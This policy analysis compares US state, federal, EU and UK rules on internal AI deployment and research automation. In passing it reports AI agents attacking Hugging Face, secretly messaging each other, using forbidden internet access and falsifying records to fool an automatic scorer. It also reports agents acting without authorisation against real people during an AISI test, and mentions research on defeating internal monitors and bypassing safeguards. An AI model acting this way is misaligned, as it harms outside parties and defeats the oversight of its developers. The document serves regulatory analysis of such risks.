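Each large developer must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it at least once a year. If the developer materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version and the reasons for the change within 30 days. The framework must cover ten subjects, two of which concern internal use. The developer must explain how it reviews risks and safeguards before deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally." It must also explain how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

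The laws define catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. Very fast AI research is not on the list, so it matters legally only if it makes one of those incidents more likely.

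Both laws also require a company to publish a report on each new model it deploys, but they define "deploy" as giving outsiders access, so the company doesn't have to publish one for a model that only its own researchers use.

The main requirement for internal models is that a large developer must send the state a confidential "summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use every three months. Because the wording is "any assessment", a company that made none that quarter would have nothing to summarize. It would still have to follow its own framework, which might promise regular assessments. Neither law lists what a summary must contain.

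These summaries are exempt from public records laws. California's Office of Emergency Services must start publishing yearly reports in January 2027, but those reports have to cover only incidents, in anonymous, combined form. Outsiders therefore have no official way to learn which companies have filed summaries since SB 53 took effect, or what the summaries contain.

The two laws differ mainly in how they operate:

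| | SB 53 | RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Recipient | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services |
| Schedule for summaries | Quarterly, or another reasonable schedule that the company chooses | Quarterly, unless the office agrees to another schedule |
| Deadline for critical safety incidents | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe one happened |
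| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Registration | None | A disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

New York's disclosure statement lists the company, its main owners and its contacts. Large developers must also pay the office's costs, much as banks and nuclear plants pay for their supervisors.

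### Which incidents count

Few events would trigger the incident deadlines, even though the deadlines look strict. A critical safety incident is one of four things: tampering with or theft of a model's weights that causes death or injury, loss of control that causes death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. Deception counts only if it shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

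It isn't clear that the attack on Hugging Face would qualify. There are no reports that it injured anyone or did a billion dollars of damage, so it could qualify only as deception. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their records, but apparently more to fool an automatic scorer than to fool people. OpenAI could argue that the attempt did not show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

The early signs would have been even less likely to count as a critical safety incident. OpenAI staff noticed around May 26 that agents were exchanging messages and reaching the internet. If that had qualified, SB 53 would have required a report by about June 10, a month before the attack. But using a forbidden connection is not necessarily deceptive, so OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that it had nothing to report. The broader incident reports that Chan and colleagues propose could include such early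 signs.

### Whistleblowers and penalties

SB 53 protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report concerns to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone in the company with the power to deal with the problem. They need reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously within the company and give them monthly updates.

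If an employee sues and shows that whistleblowing contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. This protection is fairly strong, but it doesn't cover conversations with private evaluators. An employee who took the same concern to METR instead of the attorney general would have to rely on another law or the company's own policy. The protection also doesn't cover most researchers, because they are not responsible for managing these risks, although California's general whistleblower law still protects them if they report a violation.

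The penalties are small for companies of this size, since a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Only the attorney general can sue for it, and only after learning of a possible violation. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers' tips and the attorney general's own suspicions.

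### California's approach to auditors

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to hire outside auditors every year, starting in 2030, to check whether they were following their own safety protocols, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. The delay was meant to give the auditing industry time to grow. Lawmakers removed the requirement before they passed the bill.

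In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate AI auditors but don't require labs to hire them. The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney describes the first, SB 813, as a voluntary framework for independent verification organizations, with rules on their expertise, methods and independence. It takes effect on January 1. The second, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by January 2029. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), only registered auditors may assess the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law from then on. OpenAI supported both bills. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, opposed them because it feared California would create its own auditing regime before national and international standards were ready.

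These laws could eventually make it easier to find qualified, independent auditors, but they do not give auditors a right to enter a lab.

### The gaps that Kwon and Casper identified

In *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, Kwon and Casper (2026) examined both state laws, a federal bill and the European Union's rules as of January. They argue that AI regulation follows the model of product safety, which assumes that a product endangers people only after it goes on the market. An internal research system may never reach the market, and the company uses it while still developing it. They identify three resulting gaps: unclear scope, assessments tied to fixed moments, and regulators' dependence on what companies tell them.

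The paper's main criticism of the state laws is that neither defines "extensive" internal use, which is still true of the final RAISE Act and SB 53. But the word appears in only one of the ten subjects that a framework must cover. The quarterly summaries cover internal use of any extent, so a company could not refuse to send one because it used a model only a little. The narrow definition of catastrophic risk is probably a more serious limit, because a lab can automate most of its research without mentioning this in any assessment.

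Kwon and Casper use an example to show the limits of a fixed assessment. A company assesses a system in January, then changes it every day in February with new training, tools and tasks. By March the system may have very different abilities, even though each change looked minor. A company's framework must explain how it decides when a model has changed enough to require new disclosures, which leaves the judgment to the company. The gap is wider for internal systems. The disclosures are public reports on deployed models, so a lab could completely rebuild an internal research agent without having to publish one.

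Quarterly summaries may be frequent enough at today's pace, but they would not be in an intelligence explosion. In the September paper's example, software becomes about 14 times better in the last three months before progress reaches ten times its original speed. A lab could send one summary at the start of that period and the next at the end.

**Dependence on companies.** Neither law requires a lab to send the data behind its summaries or gives state officials a right to inspect the lab. Both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those made reasonably and in good faith. This prohibition would not necessarily help with a statement like Anthropic's in August that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR questioned the wording only because it had seen the private estimates, which an official with only the public statement would not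 have.

Kwon and Casper also worry that regulators may not know which companies to question, and they say New York's registration requirement partly solves this. The problem seems minor for the leading labs, which are well known. Regulators will find it much harder to know what systems those labs use internally and what to ask about them.

New York's RAISE Act lets the state's new office consider further reporting requirements that would promote safety and transparency. The office could try to use this power to require a quarterly figure for AI's share of research, without waiting for the legislature. A lab might object that the figure has too little to do with catastrophic risk. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the public must have a chance to comment on any new rule, so the process would take time. California's office has no comparable general power.

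Legislators could also change what triggers a duty to report. Kwon and Casper suggest looking at what a system does, such as whether the company relies on its work or lets it use sensitive infrastructure. This fits research agents well, but officials would have to trust the company's description. Alternatively, the duty could begin once a company had used a set amount of compute to run its models. Compute is easier to verify, though a lab running many harmless tasks might reach the threshold before one running a few dangerous agents. A compute threshold would also make labs track compute that matters for estimating the returns to research effort.

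### Federal access to models before release

The federal government has no equivalent of the quarterly summaries. In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it does not create a licensing requirement.

The government soon put considerable pressure on companies anyway. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which were not available again until July 1. OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare, argues that these actions amount to a licensing system in practice.

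The argument describes companies' incentives persuasively. A lab that has watched the government take a competitor's best models off the market has a strong reason to seek approval before releasing its own. But an ordinary licensing system also has published criteria, deadlines and a way to appeal. In early November, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026) that officials would not disclose how the framework worked. Companies may therefore have the burden of licensing without its predictability, and outsiders can't judge whether the government treats competitors equally. Chan and colleagues warn that governments could abuse this kind of power.

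Early access can let officials learn what a model can do, such as whether it can break into a well-defended network. But they learn this late, because the 30 days are counted back from the release date. If a lab used a model in its own research for five months before releasing it, the government might first see it after four. If the lab never released the model, the framework would give officials no access.

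Access to a model also doesn't show how a lab uses it. Officials could test a research agent thoroughly without learning whether it does 5% or 50% of the company's research, which experiments it may start, or who checks its work. They are free to ask, and a company that wants a quick release might well answer, but the answer would be voluntary and the public would probably never hear about it.

### Bills in Congress and the threat to state law

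The proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require more than either state law. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025, and the Senate sent it to the Commerce Committee. Under the bill, the Department of Energy would run a program to test advanced AI for dangers including scheming and loss of control. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request.

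The bill's weakness is enforcement. It would prohibit a company from deploying a model without complying, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could refuse to take part and keep using a powerful model internally, unaffected by the ban. The ban would still give a lab a reason to comply if it planned to release the model eventually, as most labs do for commercial reasons.

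The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan draft from June 2026, would require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the draft, which would also override state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours.

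This trade could increase or reduce visibility into research. Two audits a year by people with access to internal records would probably reveal more than four summaries that a company writes itself. But the auditors would only visit, and up to six months could pass between visits. If the audits covered only the safety of released models, the country would lose the two state laws that deal with internal use and gain little visibility into it in return.

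Other proposals are pending. In *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, Restrepo (2026) wrote in July that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, could become the first comprehensive federal framework for overseeing frontier AI. By September, members of both chambers had introduced dozens of AI bills, according to Bullis (2026) in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would put evaluators inside labs, though his proposal is not yet a bill.

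In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard," according to DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force unless a court blocks it or Congress overrides it. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the Democrats' victory in the November midterms, though the new Congress could pass a federal standard.

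Both state laws let a company meet their incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict, if the state approves it. No such standard existed when Davis Polk reviewed the final RAISE Act.

### A doubling with no release and no incident

Suppose AI completes 26% of a large lab's research work on January 1, 2027, and 52% on March 31. The lab has staff in New York who use its internal models. It releases nothing during the quarter, and no incident occurs. By Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup of the lab's research from automation rises from 1.35 times to about 2.1 times. A government that wanted warning of an intelligence explosion would want to know about that increase.

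| Rule | What the lab would have to disclose |
|---|---|
| State rules on safety frameworks | Nothing, unless it materially changed its framework |
| State rules on reports for new models | Nothing, because no outsider received a model |
| State rules on internal-use summaries | A summary of any catastrophic-risk assessment, with or without the 52% |
| State rules on incidents | Nothing |
| New York's disclosure statement | Its owners and contacts, but nothing about the doubling |
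| Federal early-access framework | Nothing |
| Risk Evaluation Act, if Congress passed it | Code, training data and model weights, but only if officials asked |
| Great American AI Act, if Congress passed it | Whatever the twice-yearly audit covered |

The internal-use summary is the only existing requirement that might reveal the doubling. But a lab could comply without mentioning how much research its agents did. It could write that it had assessed the risk of its research agents evading human control and judged it to be low, as long as this accurately summarized the assessment.

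The result could be different if the lab's own framework treated research automation as a dangerous capability. A company with a commitment like Anthropic's warning threshold might have to do a new assessment after such a sharp rise, and would then have to summarize it for the state. A company that had never made the commitment would have no such duty. The laws therefore require the most disclosure from labs that have made the most commitments, which gives other labs a reason to commit to less. A lab that dropped an existing threshold would at least have to publish the change and justify it.

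SB 53 protects risk staff who reasonably believe there is a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee alarmed by the doubling probably couldn't meet that standard by pointing to a rising percentage alone.

Securities law might lead labs to disclose the information instead. Companies that sell shares to the public generally have to disclose facts that would matter to a buyer, and a sudden doubling in research automation could be one. Anthropic's warning about its acceleration threshold, for example, appeared in a filing for investors. But a lab that raised money privately would not have to make such a filing, and investors have little use for details of who was checking the agents' work.

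## European and British rules, and a side-by-side comparison

The European Union can demand more from an AI company than California or New York can, and it can fine the company far more. But it is unclear whether its rules cover a model that the company never releases. Britain has one of the strongest government teams for testing AI, but that team has no legal power over the companies.

### What the EU requires of the most capable models

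The EU's 2024 AI Act has a chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have extra duties. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the two American state laws. The Act has no revenue test, so a lab isn't exempt just because it has no sales.

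The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It must also evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act describes these duties in a few lines, and a Code of Practice published in July 2025 supplies the detail. Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show another way that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

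Each signatory writes a safety framework that divides risks into tiers and explains which it will accept. The company promises to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if the risks are acceptable. The American state laws contain no such commitment. However, Kwon and Casper point out that the company defines the tiers itself and might treat its own offices as a low-risk setting that needs weaker safeguards.

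The Code also lists the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk, according to *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025), a legal commentary updated in mid-2026. Signatories therefore have to assess whether the models that the Act covers have this ability. They also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The report must describe how the company has used the model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. It must also outline how the company plans to improve the model over the next six months, including with the help of other AI systems.

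This comes closer to the September proposal than anything in American law, but it produces a description instead of a number. A lab could probably comply with a few paragraphs that would read much the same whether AI did 26% of its research or 52%.

The report is also late for this purpose, because it is due when the model goes on the market. Pistillo notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, so under the Code the AI Office would have received the report six months after staff could start using the model. The Code can also require an update after later changes, such as access to additional tools. A lab that let a released model launch experiments without human approval might therefore have to update its report, but only if the lab itself concluded that the change had "materially undermined" its earlier safety case.

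A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. Kwon and Casper write that these duties apply throughout a model's life, even if the company never releases the model.

If the Act covered the internal models that attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI would probably have had to report the attack within five days of finding evidence of its agents' involvement on July 19 and 20. California might not have required a report. But even the European report would have come more than a week after the break-in, and the agents' earlier messages to one another would probably not have counted as a serious incident.

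The Code also calls for independent outside evaluators to assess a model before release. A company can skip this step if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if a genuine search finds no qualified evaluator. These evaluators test the model, whereas the auditors that Brundage and colleagues describe would judge how the company runs its research.

### The AI Office's powers

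The AI Office can require a company to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to check compliance. If that is not enough, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself, appoint independent experts and demand access to the source code. It can then tell the company to reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or take it off the market.

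A company that breaks the rules, refuses a request or supplies false information risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is larger. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum would be $1.5 billion, compared with California's maximum of $1 million for a violation.

The duties for general-purpose models took effect on August 2, 2025. Under the Act, the Commission could not enforce them until a year later, so the AI Office has had its full powers for only four months. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. In November 2025, the Commission proposed amending the Act, mainly to postpone the rules for "high-risk" systems such as hiring software. The proposal did not delay the powers over general-purpose models.

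These powers suit products better than research. Taking a model off the market does nothing if the model has no customers. The AI Office could tell a lab to reduce a risk in its internal work, but the Act gives it no explicit power to halt an experiment and no right to station staff in a lab.

### Whether the Act covers a model used only inside the lab

The AI Act treats models and systems separately. A model is the trained network, while a system adds what people need to use it, such as an interface and tools. The Act covers companies that place either one on the EU market. It also covers companies that put a system "into service," which includes supplying it for their own use in the EU. The Act has no equivalent phrase for models.

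A research agent is a system, so a lab that gives one to its engineers in Paris has arguably put it into service for its own use. This has little effect by itself, because most of the Act's duties for systems apply to high-risk uses, and AI research is not listed as one. The duties that matter are those for models, which depend on whether the model inside the agent counts as "placed on the market."

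Kwon and Casper answer this with Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. According to the recital, when a company builds its own model into a system and puts the system into service, the model counts as placed on the market. Labs normally have to connect a model to tools and infrastructure before staff can use it for research. Kwon and Casper therefore conclude that the Act would cover most models that labs use internally.

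Pistillo also explores a more direct argument, that a company can place something on the market without selling it. The Act's definition includes supplying a system or model for use "in the course of a commercial activity," even free of charge. The Commission's general guide to product rules describes commercial activity as supplying goods in a business-related context, and an EU deforestation regulation explicitly includes use in a company's own business. The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models give use for internal processes as one example of placing a model on the market. These guidelines are better evidence than the deforestation regulation, which concerns goods such as timber and cocoa.

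A lab that wanted to avoid the duties would have several replies:

- **Internal processes.** Recital 97 also has an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But a lab that uses an agent to build its next commercial model would struggle to call the agent inessential. The recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties. Recitals help courts interpret a law but are not binding.
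- **Research before release.** The Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A lab could say that this describes its research agent perfectly. The best response is that the exclusion is for models that people are still developing, not for tools they use to develop something else. The same model is often both, however.
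- **Scientific research.** Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think this is meant for cases such as models that safety researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them. In their view, speeding up the development of a commercial model does not qualify.
- **Work before internal use.** Article 2(8) excludes research and testing before a system or model goes on the market or into service. Pistillo thinks this arguably leaves out work that takes place before internal deployment. The Act would then not cover a model while the lab was still testing it, but could start to cover it when staff began using it in their work.
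- **Location.** "Own use" has to be in the EU, and Pistillo notes that it remains unclear how courts will interpret this. A lab could block access from its European offices. Pistillo also considers whether the Act might apply because a system's output is used in the EU, but someone would then have to argue that a new model is the output of the agent that helped to build it.

A European Commission Q&A page (2025) also weakens the case for coverage by associating systemic risk with powerful models "that are widely used." That description fits a public chatbot much better than a research agent with a few thousand users, although the agent may be more capable.

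The case for covering a research agent that a lab's European staff use every day seems stronger than the case against. Covering one that runs only in the United States is much more doubtful. Pistillo is more cautious than Kwon and Casper. He calls the issue an open question and concludes only that internal deployment "could trigger" the Act. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) introduced an earlier version of Pistillo's analysis. Apollo wants to be an embedded evaluator, so it would benefit if regulators interpreted the Act's coverage broadly.

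The dispute matters less for a model a lab intends to sell in Europe. Once the Act covers a model, the lab has to manage the model's risks throughout its life, including development. A lab could most easily avoid the rules with a model it never releases.

Even if the Act covers internal models, it is unclear what a lab would have to send. Kwon and Casper write that for these models the AI Office would mainly receive the general safety framework, because the detailed model reports are due only when a company places a model on the market. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of Recital 97, because if using a model internally counts as placing it on the market, the lab should have to send a model report too.

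### The UK AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI), which the British government set up in November 2023, tests AI models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that AISI had roughly 100 staff from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and that they had found major safety gaps in every leading model they had tested.

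AISI cannot make a company give it access to a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, consider the institute highly effective but warn that it relies on the labs' goodwill. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that when AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April, its experts needed six hours to find a way around the model's safeguards. OpenAI says it fixed the problem and that other outside testers confirmed this, but AISI could not properly test the final version before the release. An agency with the AI Office's powers could have insisted on testing it.

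Voluntary access has still let the AI Security Institute (AISI) work in areas that a product regulator might never reach. *Updates on AISI's work* lists a July 2026 account of attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier labs use internally. Neither American state law gives officials a right to test monitors this way. AISI also has voluntary collaborations with Anthropic and OpenAI, and agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but none of these gives it a standing right to watch a lab's research.

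The same list includes an accident in which AI agents took sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations during one of AISI's own routine tests of hacking ability. AISI disclosed the incident and has since tightened its security. An embedded auditor who tested a lab's strongest models would create the same danger, so the auditor's test environment would need checking too.

Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes the institute (AISI) as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow. Companies might tell AISI less if it could punish them, but while it has no powers, a company can limit its access just when a test becomes inconvenient.

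### What the British government is asking for

On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might soon be able to improve itself with little or no human involvement. AISI had briefed him in a letter published that day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), AISI warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work for more powerful systems.

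Burnham wants an international agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of major economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. Two are close to requests in the September paper: developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. So far, the government has only asked companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation.

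A cybersecurity bill that the British government plans to pass would require essential services, data centers and companies that manage other organizations' IT to report serious attacks within 24 hours. This might apply to a data center where AI agents do research, but only if it was seriously attacked.

The AI Security Institute's *Technical primer*, also published on November 30, is about research automation itself. It explains how companies use AI to build AI, what developers could do about the risks, and what evidence would help governments and the public keep track. According to the primer, AI systems already propose and test ideas in some projects, but people still set priorities and decide which ideas and results to pursue.

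A government could watch for AI beginning to set those priorities. AISI also warns that faster progress could outpace the ability to measure what models can do, assess the risks and test safeguards. A government would therefore need to compare the speed of research with the speed of safety testing. If a proper evaluation took six weeks and a lab's internal model improved substantially every four, evaluators would always be describing a model that the lab had already replaced.

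The primer covers the same main concerns as the September paper, but it imposes no duties. AISI is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. If those standards defined the indicators and many countries adopted them, labs would have a common way to report research automation, but each country's law would still determine whether they had to report it.

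### The rules side by side

The table compares Chan and colleagues' proposals with the rules and practices in place in December 2026. "Standing presence" means that an outsider has a right to remain inside a lab, and that the lab cannot withdraw this right.

| | Internal research covered | Indicators specified | Outside verification | Standing presence | Power to compel or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
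| **September paper** | Yes | Three groups of information, with few exact definitions | Auditors, or evaluation before internal use | Yes, at certain companies | Compulsory reports, but no penalties proposed; options to pause research proposed separately |
| **California's SB 53** | Only catastrophic risk from internal use | None | Not required | None | Fines up to $1 million per violation; no power to stop research |
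| **New York's RAISE Act** (from January 2027) | Only catastrophic risk from internal use | None yet, but the new office can consider further reporting rules | Not required | None | Fines up to $1 million, then $3 million; no power to stop research |
| **US federal framework** | No | None made public | Government access up to 30 days before release | None | Voluntary on paper, but officials have used export controls to force a withdrawal |
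| **EU AI Act and Code** | Disputed | No figures, but signatories evaluate models' ability to automate research and describe how they use them | Usually required before release | None | Can demand information and source code, restrict or withdraw models, and fine up to 3% of revenue |
| **UK practice** | When a lab agrees | None | Tests by AISI when a lab agrees | None | None |

### New duties, extended duties and stronger rules

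Two of the paper's requests are new. The first is for indicators of AI research progress, since none of these rules requires a lab to report what share of its research AI does, how fast its algorithms are improving, or how it divides spending between people and compute. Chan and colleagues' complaint about missing indicators therefore applies under all of these rules, but their complaint about poor coverage of internal research is less certain in Europe. The second new request is for a compulsory embedded auditor, since METR and Transluce work inside labs only by agreement.

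Most of the paper's proposals on human oversight would extend existing duties. Large developers in California must already explain how they review risks before using a model extensively in their own work, and signatories of the EU's Code must describe how they use models in research. The paper would also have developers disclose AI's part in high-stakes decisions. It would extend incident reporting to internal events that cause no injury or serious breach, such as agents secretly sending one another messages. Independent evaluation already takes place before release under the Code, and the paper suggests requiring it before internal use, which would be six months earlier in a case like GPT-4's.

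Some existing rules are stronger than the paper's proposals for visibility. California has fines, deadlines and whistleblower protection, none of which Chan and colleagues suggest. The AI Office can demand source code and take a model off the market. Signatories of the Code have promised to stop developing a model if they judge its risks unacceptable, a step the paper discusses only in its separate proposals for constraining research. The US government has gone furthest in practice, by forcing Anthropic to withdraw two models.

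The EU could probably obtain the missing figures sooner than anyone else. If a lab already sells a model in Europe, the AI Office could ask what share of the lab's research is done by AI, arguing that it needs the figure to check whether the lab has properly assessed the risk of research automation. The lab might object that the figure is unrelated to the model on sale, but it would risk a large fine if it refused to answer and its objection was rejected. New York's office would first need a new rule, and California and Britain would need new legislation.

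## Who would be covered, who would see the information and what could follow

A law based on the September paper would have to settle which companies must report, who may read the reports, and what a government may do in response. Chan and colleagues leave these questions largely open.

### Which companies would have to report

The September 2026 intelligence-explosion paper suggests two ways to choose the companies that face the stronger reporting and auditing requirements. A frontier rule would apply to companies whose AI systems are at the frontier of AI research ability. A fixed threshold would apply to every company whose systems exceed a set level of that ability.

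A rule that covers only companies at the frontier of AI keeps the list short, but as AI improves, it drops any company that falls behind, even if that company's systems are more capable than anything that existed when the law passed. With a fixed threshold, every company that has crossed it stays covered, so the list grows each year until someone raises the threshold.

| Company | Frontier rule | Fixed threshold |
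|---|---|---|
| Leading lab | Applies | Applies |
| Open-weight developer four months behind | Depends on how close to the best counts as "frontier" | Applies about four months after it first applies to the leader |
| Small firm with a strong research system | Applies if the test includes the firm's own tools | Applies if the test includes the firm's own tools |
| Foreign lab beyond the law's reach | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |

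The leading lab is an easy case as long as the test includes its internal models.

Open-weight developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can run them. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that open models are four months behind the best closed ones. If "frontier" meant within three months of the best system, the rule would never apply to a developer that stayed four months behind. Even if the rule did apply, it would miss the research other people do with the model once it is public. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that the startup Thinking Machines had four outside organizations test its open model Inkling before release. Thinking Machines could report on its own research, but it can't know how much research others automate with Inkling. The duty to report therefore has to cover whoever runs the research as well as whoever built the model.

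The same newsletter describes Intology, a startup that is a good test case for small firms. Its software, Locus, turns other companies' models into researchers. On PostTrainBench, which tests how well an AI system can improve an open-weight model through further training, Locus scored 44.7% running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. That put Intology ahead of Anthropic on the test, where Opus 5 scored 34.1% without Locus and Claude Fable 5 scored 41.8%.

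This makes research ability a poor threshold by itself. Locus scored 51.6% on an extended version of the test with a little over 4,000 hours of processor time, which would cost about $12,000 at $3 an hour. A law that covered everyone who could do this would soon cover many people. A sensible rule would cover only those who also use a minimum amount of compute for automated research. The ten-point gap also shows that a lab could stay under a threshold by testing its model without its best tools, so someone outside the lab should run the test.

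Neither rule can apply to a foreign lab with no staff, customers or data centers in the country. But if the frontier rule measured companies against the best system in the world and a foreign lab pulled far ahead, domestic labs would no longer have to report. The law should therefore compare companies only with others that it covers. To learn about the foreign lab, a government would have to test the lab's public models, gather intelligence or make an international agreement. Chan and colleagues suggest that countries share information about incidents and develop norms for reporting early-warning signs.

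The two rules could also be combined. Every company above a fixed level of ability and compute would file reports, which are fairly cheap, and only companies at the frontier would host embedded auditors, who are scarce. The open-weight developer would then file reports but not host auditors, and Intology would do neither until it worked on a much larger scale.

### Who would read the reports

Chan and colleagues want companies to report to governments and third-party auditors. They don't propose that the public see the figures.

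The reasonable level of secrecy depends on the information. If a competitor learned that AI does 52% of a lab's research, it would know that rapid automation was possible, but not how to achieve it. A list of the lab's bottlenecks and the experiments that overcame them would be far more useful to a competitor or a thief. Anthropic's redactions from METR's November report included details like these. A rule that treated all research data as equally secret would hide the percentage too.

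A regulator needs each company's figures to compare them and act if necessary. It has much less need for copies of the underlying research, and collecting five labs' methods in one government office would make that office a very attractive target for spies. Auditors could read the research at the lab, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, and send the regulator only their conclusions.

Industry-wide totals only partly hide companies' figures from their rivals. Suppose five labs together spend $10 billion a year on compute for AI researchers, and one of them spends $4 billion. That lab can subtract its own figure and learn that the other four spend $6 billion between them. If there were only two labs, each would learn the other's exact figure. The public couldn't tell from the total which lab was pulling ahead.

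The reason to tell the public more is that someone has to oversee the regulator. The House of Commons committee that asked Anthropic for METR's missing evidence could not judge METR's conclusion without it, and voters would have the same difficulty judging a regulator that published nothing. A reasonable compromise would be to publish each company's automation share and serious incidents, along with the regulator's response, after a few months. The delay would have to be shorter if progress sped up.

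### Whether shared information would calm a race

Labs often say they would slow down if their competitors did. Reports might help them do so, but the game theory is not straightforward.

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that profit from better technology. Each advance adds to the risk of a disaster that would permanently end both firms' profits, and a firm that stops developing can't restart. Suppose another month of work would raise a firm's future profits by 3%. While the risk of disaster is below 3% a month, the firm keeps going whatever its rival does. Above 3%, it would prefer to stop, provided its rival stops too. Neither firm goes past that point if each can see at once when the other has stopped. But if they find out too slowly, both may race forever, and disaster is then certain.

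The result also depends on trust, meaning how strongly each firm believes that its rival is rational and not the type that never stops. If trust is low, the firms always race to disaster, while if it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. At levels in between, they may stop immediately or never stop.

At that intermediate level, better information can at first make matters worse. A firm that would have stopped immediately may now prefer to keep going until it sees its rival stop, because it now loses less by waiting for proof. If both firms reason this way, neither stops first. Stopping immediately becomes stable again only when detection is fast enough. The model is too abstract to show whether quarterly reports would be fast enough for AI labs.

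Clark points out this drawback in his newsletter but still concludes that a slowdown would need both shared information and tools to verify it, much as nuclear arms control did.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a more realistic model in which firms can slow down and speed up again. Safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster can strike only while the best AI system is ahead of safety research. Two firms that pace themselves stay level with it. But each firm's internal AI models remain hidden from its rival for a fixed time, so either could secretly race ahead.

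Some invented numbers show how much the hidden period can matter. Suppose a month of full-speed development raises a firm's own profits by 6% and lowers its rival's by 2%. Safety research moves at half of full speed, and firms discount future profits by 5% a month. The paper's formulas then give these results:

| Monthly risk of disaster while ahead of safety research | Can the firms sustain a safe pace? |
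|---|---|
| Below 2% | No, even if they hide nothing for long |
| 2.1% | Only if models stay hidden for less than about 3.5 months |
| 2.5% | Only if models stay hidden for less than about 22 months |
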